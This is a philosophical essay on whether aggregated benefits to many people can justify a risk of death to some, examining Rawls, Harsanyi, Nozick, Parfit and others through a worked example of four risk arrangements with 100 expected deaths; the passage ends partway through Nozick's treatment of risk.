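# Aggregation and the separateness of persons: can benefits to many justify a risk of death to some?

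## What a benefit-outweighs-harm defence assumes

In moral philosophy, aggregation means adding different people's gains and losses into one total and using that total to judge what is better or what anyone may do. The separateness of persons is the idea that people live distinct lives, so a gain to one person does not by itself make up for a loss to another. The two ideas conflict over the benefit-outweighs-harm defence, a common argument that a dangerous product or technology will kill some people but help far more, and that the good exceeds the harm on balance.

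Unease about adding up benefits and harms across people is older than classical utilitarianism, the theory that total well-being determines which actions are right. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, traces it to Richard Price. In 1758, Price asked how giving one being more enjoyment than suffering differs from making a great many beings miserable so that an even greater number can be happy. He thought there was plainly a difference and could not see how a principle of general happiness would explain it. John Rawls gave the objection its famous form in 1971.

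Governments routinely weigh total benefits against total harms. Shrader-Frechette, in *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, called risk-cost-benefit analysis very likely the most used economic method in the United States for judging technological projects, from a liquefied natural gas plant to yellow dye in margarine. The analyst lists every risk, cost and benefit of a policy and converts each into dollars so that they can be combined in one sum. Hansson (2004), in *Weighing Risks and Benefits*, contrasts conventional risk analysis, which accepts an option if the total benefits outweigh the total risks, with the stricter ethical review of clinical trials, where the benefits to each participant must outweigh the risks to that participant. Hansson suspects that this difference grew out of tradition and social relations, and that nobody deliberately justified it.

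### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the defence looks like this:

1. The activity brings benefits to many people.
2. It will kill some people, or put them in danger.
3. The benefits, added up over everyone, come to more than the harms, added up over everyone.
4. It is permissible to carry out an activity whose total benefits exceed its total harms.

Most public argument about hazards concerns premises (1) and (2), which cover how well the product works and how many people it will kill. Those are questions for engineers, doctors and economists. Premise (3) depends on their answers and on a common scale, since somebody has to decide how much convenience equals a death. Premise (4) is a moral rule and contains no facts about the activity, so people who raise the separateness objection can accept every figure in the first three premises and still reject (4).

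Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, describes the same break in a simpler case, a choice between saving one person's life and preventing a very large number of minor headaches. Suppose that preventing the headaches really would produce more welfare overall. Zhang's point is that a view which justifies acts to people one at a time can accept this and still deny that we should therefore let the one person die. (The defence of a hazard asks for a bit less than that, since its conclusion is only that the activity is allowed, and nobody has to claim that there is a duty to go ahead. Its critics accordingly have to show that going ahead would be wrong. It isn't enough for them to show that holding back would be acceptable.)

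One can reject (4) and still accept that people may sometimes bear a burden for someone else's sake. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, cite a reply by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help people in need already thinks it is sometimes right to burden one person for another's benefit. That seems correct, and it rules out the crudest version of the objection. The remaining dispute is whether a favourable total is enough justification, whatever the losses are and whoever bears them.

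Some writers attack a more basic assumption, (3). C.S. Lewis argued in 1940 that when two people have equally intense toothaches, nobody suffers a toothache twice as bad. He concluded that the most one person can suffer is all the suffering there can be. On that view, there is no such thing as "the total harm of 100 deaths". Steuwer, who is sympathetic to the separateness of persons, thinks Lewis went too far. Lewis's argument rules out adding up the benefits to the many, but it also implies that a hundredth death adds no harm to the first ninety-nine. Chappell (2025), in *Separate people have independent value*, also starts from separateness but reaches the opposite conclusion, that if each person matters separately, five people being tortured to death is five times worse than one, and only views that add up harms fully respect this.

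It is also possible to keep a total and change how it is computed. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, gives a formula for two people with well-being w₁ and w₂ which takes their average and subtracts a penalty for inequality:

½(w₁ + w₂) − ¼|w₁ − w₂|

If one person has 10 and the other has 0, the plain average is 5 but the formula gives 2.5. If each has 4, both methods give 4. So the formula ranks the equal outcome above the unequal one, and the plain average does the reverse. But the formula also combines two people's fortunes into one number, so anyone who is satisfied by it was objecting to inequality rather than to aggregation. Hirose argues that no reading of the separateness of persons gives a good reason to reject aggregation as such.

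### Whose gains, whose losses, and when

Almost everybody accepts weighing benefits against harms *within* one life. Chappell and Meissner use the dentist as their example: an unpleasant hour now is worth it because it spares the same person something worse later. Steuwer compares a case within one life to a case across two. In the first, a child has a painful disability that a treatment in the city would remove, but the child would lose friends and the comfort of the countryside by moving. Whether the parents may move seems to depend on whether the child gains on balance. In the second, one child would get the treatment and another would bear the losses from the move. Steuwer thinks the parents may plausibly move even if the healthy child loses somewhat more than the disabled child gains. Attention to separate lives can therefore permit an act that the total of gains and losses condemns,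 as well as rule acts out.

Premise (3) is about which outcome contains more good, while premise (4) is about what people may do. Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, notes that some philosophers apply limits on aggregation to the goodness of outcomes, that others apply them to the question of whom we ought to save, and that someone can hold one position without the other. Somebody might think that enough headaches outweigh a death when we choose whom to help, but deny that we may *kill* a person to prevent those headaches.

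That last point depends on the difference between harming people and failing to help them. Most philosophical cases about aggregation are rescue cases, in which the danger already exists and an onlooker can avert only part of it. Hazardous industries mostly create the danger themselves, and many philosophers think harming is much harder to justify than failing to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives an example from Frances Kamm in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander could turn it onto a track where it would kill five others. Five people die either way, yet it seems clear that the bystander must not turn it. The same entry notes that an act can be a killing even if death was not certain. A poisoner whose victim dies has killed that victim even if the poison had a 20% chance of failing.

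Philosophers who want to compare people one at a time, without adding up benefits and harms, usually talk about claims and complaints. A claim is a person's reason to want an option chosen, and a complaint is their reason to object if it is not. Tomlin takes a fairly standard account from Alex Voorhoeve, in which a claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim to be saved from death at twenty is very strong on both counts, while a claim to a slightly cheaper journey is weak on both unless the traveller is desperately poor.

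Risk complicates this because nobody yet knows who will be hurt. The usual approach is to calculate expected value by multiplying each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance that 50 people die counts as 0.05 expected deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), an influential 1975 study of reactor safety introduced this measure to risk analysis, and many disciplines now treat it as the standard technical meaning of "risk".

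There are two ways to judge how a person fares. An *ex ante* judgement looks at each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. An *ex post* judgement looks at the outcomes that might come about, including what happens to whoever is harmed. Despite the name, people also make *ex post* judgements in advance, as Bovens (2014) points out in *Evaluating risky prospects*. The choice affects how strong a complaint is. On the *ex ante* approach that Rüger (2018) describes and then criticises in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, a complaint against a risk is the complaint against the certain harm, discounted by how unlikely the harm is. A 1 in 100 risk of death therefore supports a complaint one hundredth as strong as certain death does. On the *ex post* approach, if somebody is sure to die, somebody will have a full-strength complaint, even if we can't yet name them.

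### One hundred expected deaths, arranged four ways

Suppose an activity gives ten million people a small benefit each, and the best estimate is that it will cause 100 deaths. That description leaves open who is in danger. Here are four possibilities.

| Version | Who faces the danger | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared risk | The ten million beneficiaries, each independently | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 |
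| Shifted risk | 10,000 other people, who gain nothing, each independently | 1 in 100 | 10,000 × 1/100 = 100 |
| Known victims | 100 identified people, who gain nothing | Certain death | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| All-or-nothing risk | The ten million beneficiaries, all together | 1 in 100,000 | 1/100,000 × 10,000,000 = 100 |

In *Evaluating life or death prospects*, Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012) describe minimising the expected loss of lives as the utilitarian objective in such choices. That objective produces a four-way tie here.

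The tie extends to premise (3). Let b be the benefit to each of the ten million and L the loss from one death, and assume for simplicity that both are the same for everybody. Total benefits exceed total expected harms when 10,000,000 × b > 100 × L, or b > L/100,000. If a death costs its victim forty years, L/100,000 is about three and a half hours of life. So (3) is true in every version or in none, depending on whether the benefit is worth more to each person than about three and a half hours of life.

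But the same inequality means different things for the people involved in each case, and premise (3) does not reflect these differences. With shared or all-or-nothing risk, each beneficiary gains b and bears an expected loss of L/100,000, so the total is favourable exactly when each person's prospects improve. With shifted risk, the total can be just as favourable while each of the 10,000 exposed people bears an expected loss of L/100, or about 146 days, and gets nothing in return. Each of them is a net loser *ex ante*, meaning that their prospects are worse with the activity than without it, before anyone knows the outcome. With known victims, 100 people each lose the full forty years.

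The expected figure also does not show how many people are likely to die. With shared or shifted risk, the toll will almost always fall between about 70 and 130, and the chance that nobody dies is less than one in 10⁴³. With known victims, the toll is exactly 100. With all-or-nothing risk, there is a 99.999% chance that nobody dies and a 0.001% chance that ten million people do, so the toll is never close to the expected 100.

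### Should the arrangement matter?

Bovens illustrates nearly the same problem with a simple food safety example. It has three people and three equally likely states of the world, with survival worth 1 and death worth 0. In the first case, everyone dies in one state and no one dies in the others. In the second, one person dies in each state, but a different person each time. In the third, the same person dies in every state. Average expected utility is 2/3 in all three cases, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them. A utilitarian is also indifferent between each of them and a regulated market, where everyone survives but pays enough to reduce their utility to 2/3 for certain.

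Someone who is not indifferent between the arrangements could have any of four concerns, which favour different arrangements. A wish to avoid catastrophe counts only against the arrangement where all three people die together. Dislike of unequal prospects counts only against the one where one person is doomed from the start. Dislike of unequal outcomes counts against both arrangements in which one person dies and two live but, oddly, not against everyone dying, since everyone then ends up equal. A concern to spare individuals from gambling with their lives counts against every arrangement except the one with a doomed person, who faces no uncertainty. Bovens grants that in food safety this last preference may seem so inhumane as to be ludicrous. All four concerns are precise enough to use in calculations. To penalise individual gambles, for example, an analyst can average the square roots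 of a person's possible utilities and then square the result. A one in three chance of death then scores 4/9, which is worse than a guaranteed utility of 2/3.

There is a good case for counting only expected deaths, because anyone who also cares about the pattern of deaths will sooner or later accept more expected deaths to get a better pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples. Some people would rather run a 1 in 1,000 risk that one person dies than a 1 in 100,000 risk that fifty die together. To avoid a disaster, they accept 0.001 expected deaths instead of 0.0005, which is twice as many. Some would rather expose a hundred people to a 1% risk each than one person to a 90% risk, accepting 1 expected death instead of 0.9. The entry treats both preferences as morally reasonable and counts it against expected-utility reasoning that it forbids them. A defender of counting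 only expected deaths can answer that acting on these preferences leads to more deaths, and that the people who would have lived are just as separate as anyone else.

This answer has much less force in the four versions above, because their expected deaths are equal. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *VSL vs. the Social Welfare Function Approach*, use the labels "risk equity" and "catastrophe aversion" for two of the preferences at issue. Either preference, even if used only as a tie-breaker, would rank some of the versions above others. Anyone who insists that the versions are tied must hold that it makes no moral difference whether 100 already identified people will die or ten million people each run a tiny risk in return for a benefit, which is a much stronger claim than that numbers matter.

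Besides the pattern of risk, the count omits whether people chose the risk or could have avoided it. Bovens imagines equal numbers of deaths among base-jumpers and urban cyclists, and thinks it reasonable to spend the safety budget on the cyclists because the jumpers chose the greater danger. In the running example, it could likewise matter whether the ten million agreed to the risk, or whether the 10,000 could have moved away.

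Even when compared only by who bears what, the four versions can't be put in a single order. Before the event, shared risk and all-or-nothing risk give each person the same benefit and the same 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Afterwards, shared risk will almost certainly look like the known-victims version, with about 100 people dead and ten million slightly better off. Philosophers disagree about which of these resemblances should guide the judgement.

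## Rawls: why one person's gain does not make up for another's loss

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) objects to extending one person's prudence to a whole society. He accepts that people may balance their own losses against their own gains, and may make a sacrifice now for a greater advantage later. He then describes how someone might apply the same reasoning to a society. If a society's well-being consists of its members' satisfactions, just as a person's well-being consists of satisfactions at different moments of a life, it seems natural for the society to do what a prudent person does and aim for the largest total.

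A prudent person can weigh gains against losses from a single point of view, but a society has no such point of view. Rawls thinks the utilitarian tradition supplied one with the impartial spectator, a figure he associates with David Hume and Adam Smith. The spectator knows all the relevant facts, has nothing at stake and sympathises equally with everyone. To judge an arrangement, the spectator imagines being each affected person in turn, responds to every pain and pleasure as that person would, and approves or disapproves according to the net result.

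Suppose an arrangement gives nine people a pleasure of 2 each and a tenth person a pain of 10. The spectator gets a total of 18 − 10 = 8 and approves. This would make sense for someone who was going to live all ten lives, because they would enjoy the pleasures as well as suffer the pain. But nobody will, and the tenth person gets only the pain. The spectator's method merges ten people into one, which is why Rawls writes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

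The utilitarian philosopher J.J.C. Smart put the opposing view as a question, which Rawls quotes. If it is rational for me to choose the pain of the dentist to prevent a toothache, why is it not rational for me to choose a similar pain for Jones, when that is the only way to spare Robinson a toothache as bad as mine? Rawls's account suggests an answer. I go to the dentist because the relief I get makes the pain worth it for me. Jones would have the pain without the relief. There might still be a good reason to hurt Jones, such as preventing something far worse, but it can't be that the pain is worth it for Jones, because Robinson's relief doesn't benefit Jones even if it is greater than Jones's pain.

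Rawls calls the extension of prudence the most natural way of arriving at utilitarianism, but acknowledges that it is not the only one. He also knows of no classical utilitarian who clearly asserts that everyone's desires form one system, though he thinks the idea is implicit in F.Y. Edgeworth and finds hints of it in Henry Sidgwick. The most explicit statement he knows comes from C.I. Lewis, whose theory of right action, Rawls says, was not utilitarian. So Rawls is partly reconstructing reasoning that he thinks utilitarians must have relied on.

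### The original position and the refusal to gamble

Rawls agrees that moral judgements should be impartial, but he thinks it is better to achieve this by letting people with conflicting claims choose the rules themselves, under fair conditions, than by treating them as one person. He calls these conditions the original position. People choose the principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or even what they value in life. Each tries only to protect their own interests, but they can't rig the choice because they don't know which rules would favour them.

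Rawls argues that people who don't know their place in society would choose equal basic liberties for everyone. They would then allow inequalities of wealth and authority only under fair equality of opportunity, and only if those inequalities improve the position of the people who have least, a condition called the difference principle. Because they don't know their place, they have no reason to accept less than an equal share, so they start from equality. Whoever gains least from a departure from equality then has something like a veto over it.

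Why wouldn't they take a chance on a society with a few miserable people and a great many happy ones? Rawls compares their choice to the maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst possible results. He illustrates the rule with three decisions whose results depend on circumstances that the chooser can't control:

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Plain average |
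|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −$700 | $800 | $1,200 | $433 |
| B | −$800 | $700 | $1,400 | $433 |
| C | $500 | $600 | $800 | $633 |

Maximin selects C, whose worst result is still a gain of $500. C also has the highest average here, but if A's best result were $2,400 instead of $1,200, A would have the highest average, about $833, and maximin would still select C. Rawls says that maximin is a poor rule for most decisions. It becomes plausible when the chooser has no good basis for estimating likelihoods, cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could end up with something intolerable under the other options. He thinks the original position has all of these features to a high degree. The parties know nothing about the probable state of their society, his two principles secure a satisfactory minimum, and the principle of utility might, under some conditions,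 permit serious losses of liberty.

He has a further argument that doesn't need maximin. The parties are making an agreement, and nobody can agree in good faith to terms that they may turn out to be unable to keep. Under the principle of utility, some people might have to accept worse prospects over their whole lives because others gain more. Rawls doubts that anyone could honestly promise to go along with that. (He sets aside the sacrifices that people make in an emergency, when some or all have to pitch in.)

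Rawls's principles govern basic institutions, not single products. These institutions are the constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, which shape what people can expect from birth. Rawls warns that there is no reason to assume in advance that the principles will suit every other case. Legislators make rules about a drug or a power station at a later stage, under a just constitution. It would therefore be a mistake to use the difference principle to ban any product that leaves the worst-off slightly worse off. If any part of Rawls's argument applies to products, it is his criticism of the spectator's reasoning, because people who defend a product by saying that its benefits outweigh its harms reason in the same way.

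### Harsanyi's equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s and reached the opposite result. Harsanyi's chooser also doesn't know who they will be, but assumes an equal chance of being anyone. If there are n people with levels of well-being u₁, u₂, … uₙ, the chooser's expected well-being is

(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

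which is simply average well-being. A chooser who wants the best prospects will therefore pick the society with the highest average. Compare a society where nine people have 10 and one has 1 with a society where all ten have 8. Harsanyi's chooser takes the unequal society, with an average of 9.1 against 8. Rawls's parties take the equal one, with a minimum of 8 against 1. In a population of fixed size, the highest average is also the highest total, so Harsanyi seems to have got adding up out of self-interest alone, with no need for a sympathetic spectator.

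Rawls replies that the chooser has no evidence for the 1/n and treats the possibilities as equally likely only because nothing is known about them. He thinks a decision this grave, which the parties must be able to defend to their descendants, needs probabilities with some basis in fact. He also doubts that the sum means anything. In an ordinary gamble, one person values all the outcomes by their own aims. Here u₁ measures one life by one person's aims and u₂ measures another life by someone else's, so the chooser has to proceed as if they had no aims of their own. This second doubt matters less when the harm is death, which is bad by almost anyone's aims.

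On whether the chooser should assume a 1/n chance of being each person, the two sides look about even to an outsider. A defender of Harsanyi can say that the equal chance is just a way of giving everyone's life the same weight, not a forecast. Rawls anticipates this reply and says it amounts to stipulating the principle of utility indirectly. But Rawls also chooses what the veil hides, including the information that would make a gamble reasonable. He grants that if the chooser were averse enough to risk, average utilitarianism could come very close to the difference principle in practice, at least for economic benefits.

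Hirose points out that Harsanyi also had a theorem that doesn't use the veil. Suppose that individual and social preferences both obey the standard axioms for rational choice under risk, and that society favours any change that is better for some people and worse for nobody. Social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi needs the veil only to make the weights equal, so Rawls's doubts about the 1/n don't affect most of this result.

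Steuwer discusses Thomas Nagel's complaint that a choice behind the veil may treat other people's actual lives as one chooser's possible lives. In the unequal society above, Harsanyi's chooser runs only a one in ten risk of the bad life, but somebody will certainly live it. Nagel also made this complaint against Rawls. It seems weaker there because Rawls's parties pay so much attention to the worst position, but they too think only about what might happen to themselves.

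### Does separateness rule out adding?

Although he was a utilitarian, Sidgwick thought the distinction between one person and another was fundamental. Steuwer uses this to separate two demands that critics conflate. The first is that nobody should *argue* for a moral principle by treating society as a single person. The second is that the principle itself should not permit certain trade-offs between people, whatever the argument for it. Utilitarians can meet the first demand by finding a better argument, and Harsanyi's theorem is a candidate. A critic needs the second demand to reject premise (4), that an activity is permissible if its total benefits exceed its total harms.

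Even if the critic is right about that, Rawls's own principles don't follow. McKerlie (1988), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, distinguishes using separateness to oppose a moral view from using it to support one. McKerlie thinks Rawls's remarks about the plurality of persons would at most refute utilitarianism, and the difference principle would still need a separate defence.

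Hirose's case against the objection is broader and depends on what "aggregation" means. Hirose's *Moral Aggregation* (2014) sets four conditions for it. People's well-being must be comparable. It must not matter who has which level of well-being. A change that is better for some and worse for nobody must be an improvement. The fourth condition, continuity, is roughly that a small enough change in someone's well-being can't reverse a clear ranking.

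Leximin fails this last condition, as a review of *Moral Aggregation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. Leximin is a version of maximin that breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. For example, it ranks an outcome where two people have 10 and 100 above one where they have 10 and 50. If the 10 in the better outcome falls to 9.999, the ranking flips. Rawls raised much the same difficulty for the difference principle, under which a billion dollars for the better-off can depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He answered that real institutions don't present such choices. That answer is weaker for products, since a new technology can bring large gains to most people and a trivial loss to somebody poor.

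Hirose finds aggregation, defined this way, consistent with the separateness of persons. The objection that totals ignore individual points of view does not apply to Harsanyi's chooser, who considers every person's point of view and still arrives at an average. Hirose's formula also addresses the objection about distribution, because it penalizes inequality.

A critic of hazards can concede nearly all of this. The benefit-outweighs-harm defence relies on the plain total, not on just any formula that meets four conditions, and it treats a favourable total as enough to make a hazard permissible. If respect for separate persons requires correcting the total for who gets what, premise (4) is false as it stands, and the defender has to show that the hazard passes the corrected test. Hirose gives good reason to think that this test may still be a kind of sum.

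Norcross (2008), in *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, divides the objection into a claim about which outcomes are better and a claim about what people may do. Norcross finds it untenable to deny that harms to different people add up to a worse outcome, and argues that the claim about what people may do depends on other distinctions, such as the one between killing and letting die. Two cases from Philippa Foot illustrate this. In one, a rescuer can save either five people from drowning or one person somewhere else. In the other, the rescuer can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Both cases set five lives against one, but Foot thinks the difference between them matters a great deal. The six people are equally separate in both cases, so their separateness can't explain the moral difference.

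That seems right, and it means a critic of hazards also needs an account of why harming people is special. Robert Nozick tried to build one on the same idea of separate lives. But it doesn't make premise (4) true. Norcross observes that almost all consequentialists (people who judge acts by their results) reject the distinction between killing and letting die, and anyone who accepts it already knew they disagreed with consequentialists.

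A compromise is to add up benefits across people but give more weight to those that go to the worse off. Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, argues that such a theory is compatible with the separateness of persons because it takes account of whose life each gain or loss affects. Brink (2020), in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, argues that separateness raises the question of how far to aggregate but does not answer it, and defends selective over unrestricted aggregation.

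In the known-victims version of the running example, the plain total is favourable once each of the ten million beneficiaries gains more than about three and a half hours of life. Giving priority to the worse off raises this threshold. If we count each victim's loss a hundred times over, because early death leaves a person so badly off, the threshold rises to about two weeks, and many products would fail it. But with a billion beneficiaries instead of ten million, it falls back to three and a half hours. Whatever finite weight we give to the victims' losses, benefits to enough people can still outweigh them. Someone who finds that unacceptable needs a limit on which benefits may count towards the total at all, and Brink's selective aggregation allows for one.

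Some philosophers, including Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, think that giving priority to the worse off also neglects the separateness of persons. Such priority gives extra weight to a bad result even when a choice affects only one person, so it can count against a gamble that is good for that person. *Competing Claims and the Separateness of Persons* (2022) argues that this objection actually rests on intuitions about the worse off, which are unrelated to separateness.

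Critics also suspect utilitarians of treating people as interchangeable, like banknotes. Chappell's *The Separateness of Persons* (2012) describes Connie, who has enough anti-venom for one of two poison victims. Connie sees that the total will be the same either way and stops caring which of them she saves. Her indifference is a serious fault, but Chappell denies that utilitarianism is to blame for it. We can compare two values without thinking that one replaces the other, and a greater gain outweighs a loss without cancelling it. A utilitarian can therefore care about each victim separately and regret the death of whichever one Connie doesn't save.

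This is a good answer to Rawls's picture of a spectator for whom pains and pleasures cancel out. But regret changes only the decision-maker's feelings, not the decision. Each of the 100 known victims will die whether or not the manufacturer is sorry, and may reasonably dispute that the manufacturer was entitled to cause a death it regrets.

### Parfit on the boundary between lives

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) poses a more radical challenge by arguing that the boundary between one life and another is less deep than the objection requires. Suikkanen sets out the reasoning in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*. On Parfit's view, being the same person over time consists in psychological links such as memory, intention and character, and there is no soul or other further fact beyond them.

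To support this, Parfit imagines a surgeon replacing a person's cells, a few at a time, with cells like Greta Garbo's. The patient is plainly the same person at the start and plainly a different one by the end. Someone who believes in souls has to say that at some exact point, replacing a few more cells ends the patient's life. Parfit says that in the middle of the range, the question of whether the patient is still the same person has no answer. He also imagines surgeons transplanting the two halves of his brain into the bodies of his two brothers, so that both patients wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be Parfit, since they are two different people, but it would be odd to say he died when both transplants succeeded. He concludes that psychological links, rather than identity, are what matter in survival.

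Suikkanen finds three ways in which Parfit uses this against the separateness objection. If the unity of a life is less deep, it is less plausible that this unity justifies a person in maximising over their own lifetime. If I am less closely tied to my future self, the gap between me and other people is smaller by comparison. And if a person's existence consists only of ordinary physical and psychological facts, whatever separateness remains may matter less. Parfit concluded only that his view gives utilitarianism some support.

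Suikkanen notes that critics such as Susan Wolf and Robert Adams deny that persons would matter any less if Parfit were right about identity, and Steuwer also argues that separateness keeps its importance. Parfit's argument can also be reversed. If my tie to next week's self is weak, my visit to the dentist starts to look like the case of Jones and Robinson. That gives me a reason to doubt that my future relief fully compensates me now, but it gives Jones no reason to feel compensated by Robinson's relief. Parfit's argument applies especially poorly to deaths from hazardous products, because the links he cares about end when the victim dies. The strangers who go on using the product don't remember the victim's life or carry out the victim's plans.

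### Shared risk and shifted risk

In the shared-risk version, suppose each person's benefit is worth five hours of life. The 1 in 100,000 risk of death costs each of them about three and a half hours, so everyone's prospects improve. Each of them can accept the risk for the same kind of reason that they accept the dentist, and nobody has to add one person's gains to another's. Rawls's refusal to gamble doesn't obviously apply either. The possible result is certainly grave, but the likelihood is known and people care about the benefit. (If 1 in 100,000 were little more than a guess, the case for caution would be stronger.)

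The comparison with the dentist is imperfect because the dentist's patient actually gets the relief. Here about 100 people will die, and most of what they had in return was a good prospect that was never realized. Nagel's complaint about actual and possible lives applies to them. Rawls's argument against the spectator doesn't settle whether a good prospect is enough to justify the risk to the people who die from it.

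Shifted risk is much easier to classify. Each of the 10,000 exposed people loses an expected 146 days and gains nothing, so the total is favourable only when we add the benefits to ten million others. This is the spectator's reasoning, and the objection applies in full, even though each exposed person has a 99% chance of surviving. The beneficiaries could change the situation by compensating the exposed group. Each gains five hours and could give up the equivalent of three and a half, which would make up the group's whole expected loss and still leave the beneficiaries better off. A favourable total shows that this compensation is possible, but not that it will happen.

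A defender might say instead that the burdens even out over time. Suppose a thousand such projects each put a different random 10,000 people at risk. A typical person then faces the danger about once and benefits about a thousand times, gaining roughly 5,000 hours for an expected loss of 3,500. Edgeworth argued similarly that self-interested people would accept the principle of utility as a standard for policy. Rawls grants that the argument may work for lesser questions, provided that each decision has small and temporary effects and something ensures that the losers vary at random. A series of hazards that repeatedly affects the same town does not meet these conditions. Arguably, neither does any project that exposes people to a 1 in 100 risk of death, since the hundred or so people it kills cannot benefit from later projects.

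## Nozick: rights as limits on what may be done for the general good

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick also starts from the example of going to the dentist. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks why some people shouldn't make sacrifices for the overall social good, just as one person makes them for a later benefit. He answers that there are only individual people, and that society is not a further being that makes a sacrifice now and enjoys the reward later. Using one person to help others "uses him and benefits the others. Nothing more." Nozick thinks nobody is entitled to force such a sacrifice on anyone, least of all a government.

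Rawls used a similar thought to criticize a way of reasoning about society. Nozick turns it into what he calls a side constraint, a limit on how people may treat others that holds even when breaking it would bring about more good. We may pursue any goals we like, but only by acts that stay within these constraints.

### Constraints and goals

A side constraint differs from a policy of minimizing rights violations, which Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights". He imagines a mob, enraged by a crime, that is about to kill and burn its way through part of a town. Punishing a person known to be innocent would calm it. Suppose the mob would otherwise kill five people, and the punishment is death. Someone who wants to minimize violations should execute the innocent person, since one violation is fewer than five, but someone who treats the right not to be killed as a side constraint must refuse.

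Nozick asks whether it is irrational to care so much about a right and then let more violations of it happen. He answers with Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means, which he illustrates with a borrowed tool. If the owner lets you break a condition of the loan whenever the gain is large enough, the object is still a tool, but with stricter terms of use. A person whom others may sacrifice whenever the gain is large enough is in much the same position.

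The five people in the mob's path are also separate persons, and they too lose everything and get nothing in return. McKerlie reads Nozick's basic complaint as being that other people's gains do not outweigh a victim's loss. That is a claim about how good an outcome is, and it wouldn't show any moral difference between violating a constraint and failing to stop others from violating it. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick's chapter moves illicitly from "to some extent" to "entirely". The mistake is easy to make here because a reason against sacrificing people can be strong without being strong enough to outweigh every possible gain.

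Nozick claims less than his rhetoric suggests. He calls his argument a promising sketch. He argues that if there are any side constraints, the best explanation is that people lead distinct lives, and that a ban on aggression follows from this fact. He accepts that a reader can avoid the conclusion by rejecting all side constraints. The argument is therefore mainly for people who already think, as most do, that it would be wrong to execute the innocent person.

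Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, argues that constraints conflict with acting in everyone's interest. As a simple illustration, suppose nobody yet knows which of the six people is the scapegoat and which five the mob will kill. Executing the scapegoat raises each person's chance of survival from one in six to five in six, so all six have a reason to want it. Kowalczyk instead argues from series of choices over time, and concludes that consequentialism may respect actual people better than constraints do.

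### One premise, two politics

Nozick also uses the separateness of persons against Rawls. Rawls had described the difference principle as an agreement to treat the distribution of natural talents as a common asset, so that gifted people gain from their gifts only on terms that help those who have least. Nozick replies that some will complain, in the words Rawls used against utilitarianism, that this fails to take seriously the distinction between persons. A gifted surgeon's abilities, for example, become a resource for other people. One can answer that the principle pools only the benefits of the surgeon's talent and makes no claim on the surgeon. Nozick thinks this answer works only if one distinguishes very sharply between people and their abilities, and he doubts that much of a person remains once the abilities are set aside.

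*The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces the disagreement to different views of which aspects of a person matter morally, and argues that separateness fits Nozick's theory better than Rawls's. Roughly, Rawls is concerned with whether each person could accept the rules that shape their life, so anyone the rules leave destitute has a complaint. Nozick is concerned with what people do to one another. On his view, forcing you to contribute to someone's welfare violates your rights, but failing to give you something you badly need does not.

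It seems doubtful that the separateness of persons favours either a rich taxpayer or a poor person who needs medical treatment. The taxpayer gets nothing from the poor person's treatment, but the poor person also gets nothing from the taxpayer's untouched income. To decide between them we need to know who is entitled to the money, and we can't work that out from the fact that they are two people.

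For hazards, the important part of Nozick's view is this asymmetry between harming and not helping. In Foot's drowning case, a rescuer who can reach either five people or one violates nobody's rights by going either way, unless, for example, the rescuer has promised to help. Nozick's constraints therefore do very little to settle that choice. But driving over the trapped person to reach the five would violate that person's rights. The maker of a hazardous product is more like the driver, because the 100 people the product kills had a right not to be killed. The ten million users had no right to have the product invented, so if nobody had made it, they would have missed a benefit but not been wronged.

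A manufacturer arguably does not *use* the people its product kills, since the product would work just as well if it killed nobody, whereas the mob is calmed by the scapegoat's death. But Nozick's constraint is broader than his talk of using people suggests, since it covers physical aggression and other crossings of what he calls a person's boundary. He points out, in a note on compensation, that places to dump harmful side effects are themselves resources with a price. A factory owner who fills the neighbours' lungs with smoke is using them as a dump without paying. This description fits pollution better than it fits an occasional explosion.

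### How small a chance violates a right?

The harm discussed so far has been certain, but Nozick also needed an account of risk because he wanted to defend a minimal state against anarchists. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, such a state has to stop people from enforcing their rights privately, and he justified this by the danger that private enforcement poses to everyone else.

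Nozick admits that risk is a serious problem for a theory of natural rights. If breaking someone's arm violates their rights, it is unclear whether a one in a million chance of breaking it does too. He considers drawing a line at some level of expected harm. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the line would have to be very low. Suppose, for illustration, that a death counts as a harm of $10 million. A 1 in 100,000 risk of death is then an expected harm of $100, and an expected harm of one penny corresponds to a risk of one in a billion, so banning any greater risk would stop people from driving to work.

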